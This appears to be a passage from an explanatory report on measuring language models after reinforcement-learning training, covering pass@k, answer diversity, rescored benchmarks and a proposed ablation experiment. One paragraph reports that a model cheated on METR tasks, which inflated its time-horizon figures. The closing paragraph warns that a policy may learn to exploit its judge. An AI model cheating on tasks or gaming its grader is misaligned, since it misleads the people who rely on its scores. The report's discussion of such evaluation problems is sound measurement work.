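All five kinds of training improved mathematics and code by similar amounts, but the open-ended scores differed widely. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the Arena-Hard score by 37.7 points, though part of that gain probably came from the base model learning to answer questions properly. Training on chat requests raised it by another 15.2 points. A larger set of checkable questions didn't close this gap. A model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions scored only 65.0.

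The policies trained with a reward model also wrote longer answers, but length explains little of the difference. Adjusting Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting shrank the gap between chat and mathematics training only from 15.2 to 14.2 points. Using Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead of Qwen2-72B shrank it more, to 7.7 points on Arena-Hard and from 31.3 to 13.0 on AlpacaEval. The ranking stayed the same under both judges, so the scores are stronger evidence of which policy is better than of the size of the gap, though no people rated the outputs.

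### Giving both models the same number of attempts

A trained model that beats its starting model on one attempt may have gained a new ability, or it may use an old one more reliably. To tell these apart, researchers measure *pass@k*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in $k$ attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is $s$, the chance of at least one success is

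$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

The comparison is fair only if both models get the same number of attempts (*matched budgets*). In this invented example with two questions, training makes the model more reliable on the first question but unable to solve the second.

| Model | Chance on question 1 | Chance on question 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

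Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found this pattern in real models. They gave models up to 16,384 attempts per question and recorded which questions each could solve. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that its starting model solved. The larger models also lost more questions than they gained, though by a smaller margin.

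On one type of graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100%. On AIME 2024, the starting model overtook the ProRL version, reaching 93.3% against 83.3% after 8,192 attempts, a difference of three questions.

The shrinkage isn't inevitable. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. On the Minerva set of science and mathematics problems, the reinforcement-learning model scored 40.81% with one attempt per problem, and the imitation model 36.03%. With 256 attempts, the imitation model scored 66.91% and the reinforcement-learning model 55.15%.

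A serious objection is that a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would include the right one more than 99.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rare false acceptances can affect their results at large budgets.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was correct and a language-model judge also found its reasoning correct. Under ordinary pass@k, which checks only the answer, a 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on AIME. Under the stricter count, the trained version stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was smaller on two easier sets, and it showed no improvement over the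 base model on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also found lasting gains in code, where a lucky guess rarely passes the tests. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench. The result depends partly on the tasks, since Wu and colleagues tested an AceReason model of the same size on a broader set of non-mathematical tasks and counted 23 gains and 47 losses. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves by sound reasoning, but often makes other solutions harder to find.

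For open-ended work, performance on a single attempt usually matters most. A base model that writes one excellent report in 8,192 attempts is of little use if no program can pick it out.

### Fewer different answers

Wu and colleagues also measured how varied the final answers were by having each model answer every question 32 times and calculating the entropy of the answers from the share of attempts that gave each one. For ProRL, average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% while the entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, equivalent to going from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. The model's predictions of each token became slightly less certain, though, so a model can vary its wording without varying its answers.

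Less variety in a model's answers is an improvement when only one answer is right, but would be a loss when many are good, such as when a user asks for a novel to read on a long flight. A benchmark that scores one output per prompt can't detect this loss, but a developer can by sampling many outputs for the same request and counting how many are substantially different.

### Scores that depend on the scoring method

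Tu and colleagues rescored published models with the same checker, similar prompts and the average of 32 single attempts.

| Model | Test | Published score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.70 | 30.94 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.33 | 31.46 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.60 | 66.46 |
| Polaris-7B | AMC 2023 | 89.00 | 93.59 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.00 | 51.56 |
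| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | AMC 2023 | 79.29 | 85.70 |

Of the 14 scores Tu and colleagues compared, eight fell and six rose. They attribute inflated published scores partly to averaging over many attempts, but averaging only makes a single-attempt score more precise. Differences in prompts, settings or test versions are more likely causes. One question on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points, and random variation alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points. The comparison also doesn't show how much the gains from training changed, because measuring that requires rescoring the starting model too.

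Cheating can change a score greatly. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. No counting rule can recover how the model would have done without cheating, because a run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could have finished the task properly. METR also considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

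For research, the measurement closest to real use is whether specialists accept the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave research questions from unpublished work to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and the study didn't compare models before and after training on checkable tasks. It shows that agents can complete the most easily checked parts of a project and still produce research that specialists reject.

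### An experiment to separate specification error from lack of transfer

If the reward rises but the reports don't improve, a developer can find out whether the reward or the task is the cause by changing them one at a time, as Yin and colleagues did. The starting model should already follow instructions, so that gains from learning to answer questions aren't mistaken for transfer.

| Run | Training task | Reward |
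|---|---|---|
| A | Short transport questions | Match with the stored answer |
| B | The same short questions | A judge trained on specialists' ratings of whole answers |
| C | Transport reports | The same judge |
| D | The same short questions | Random |

The developer first checks that run A improved on new short questions and that people agree with the verifier's decisions, which rules out a failure to learn and verifier error. Specialists whose ratings did not train the judge then compare reports from each run with reports from the untrained model, without knowing which is which.

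Suppose the specialists prefer the trained model's report 48% of the time for run A, 55% for run B and 70% for run C. Only the reward changed between A and B, so the 7-point gap measures specification error. Only the task changed between B and C, so the 15-point gap measures lack of transfer. Run D shows how much the reports change when the reward carries no information. If run C doesn't improve the reports either, the experiment can't separate the causes, because the judge or the amount of training may be inadequate.

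The same subtraction gives different results for different proxy tasks when applied to the AlpacaEval scores in Yin and colleagues' table. With mathematics problems, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points, and switching to chat requests added another 26.9, so most of the shortfall came from the task. With web questions, the two changes added 12.7 and 13.4 points, so the reward and the task contributed about equally. These figures are only a rough guide, because a reward model took the place of the specialists and another model did the scoring.

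The policy may learn to exploit the judge in runs B and C, so the developer should have people rate samples throughout training and stop using the judge's scores if they rise while the human ratings fall. The developer should also repeat each run several times, since a 7-point difference between two single runs could be due to chance.
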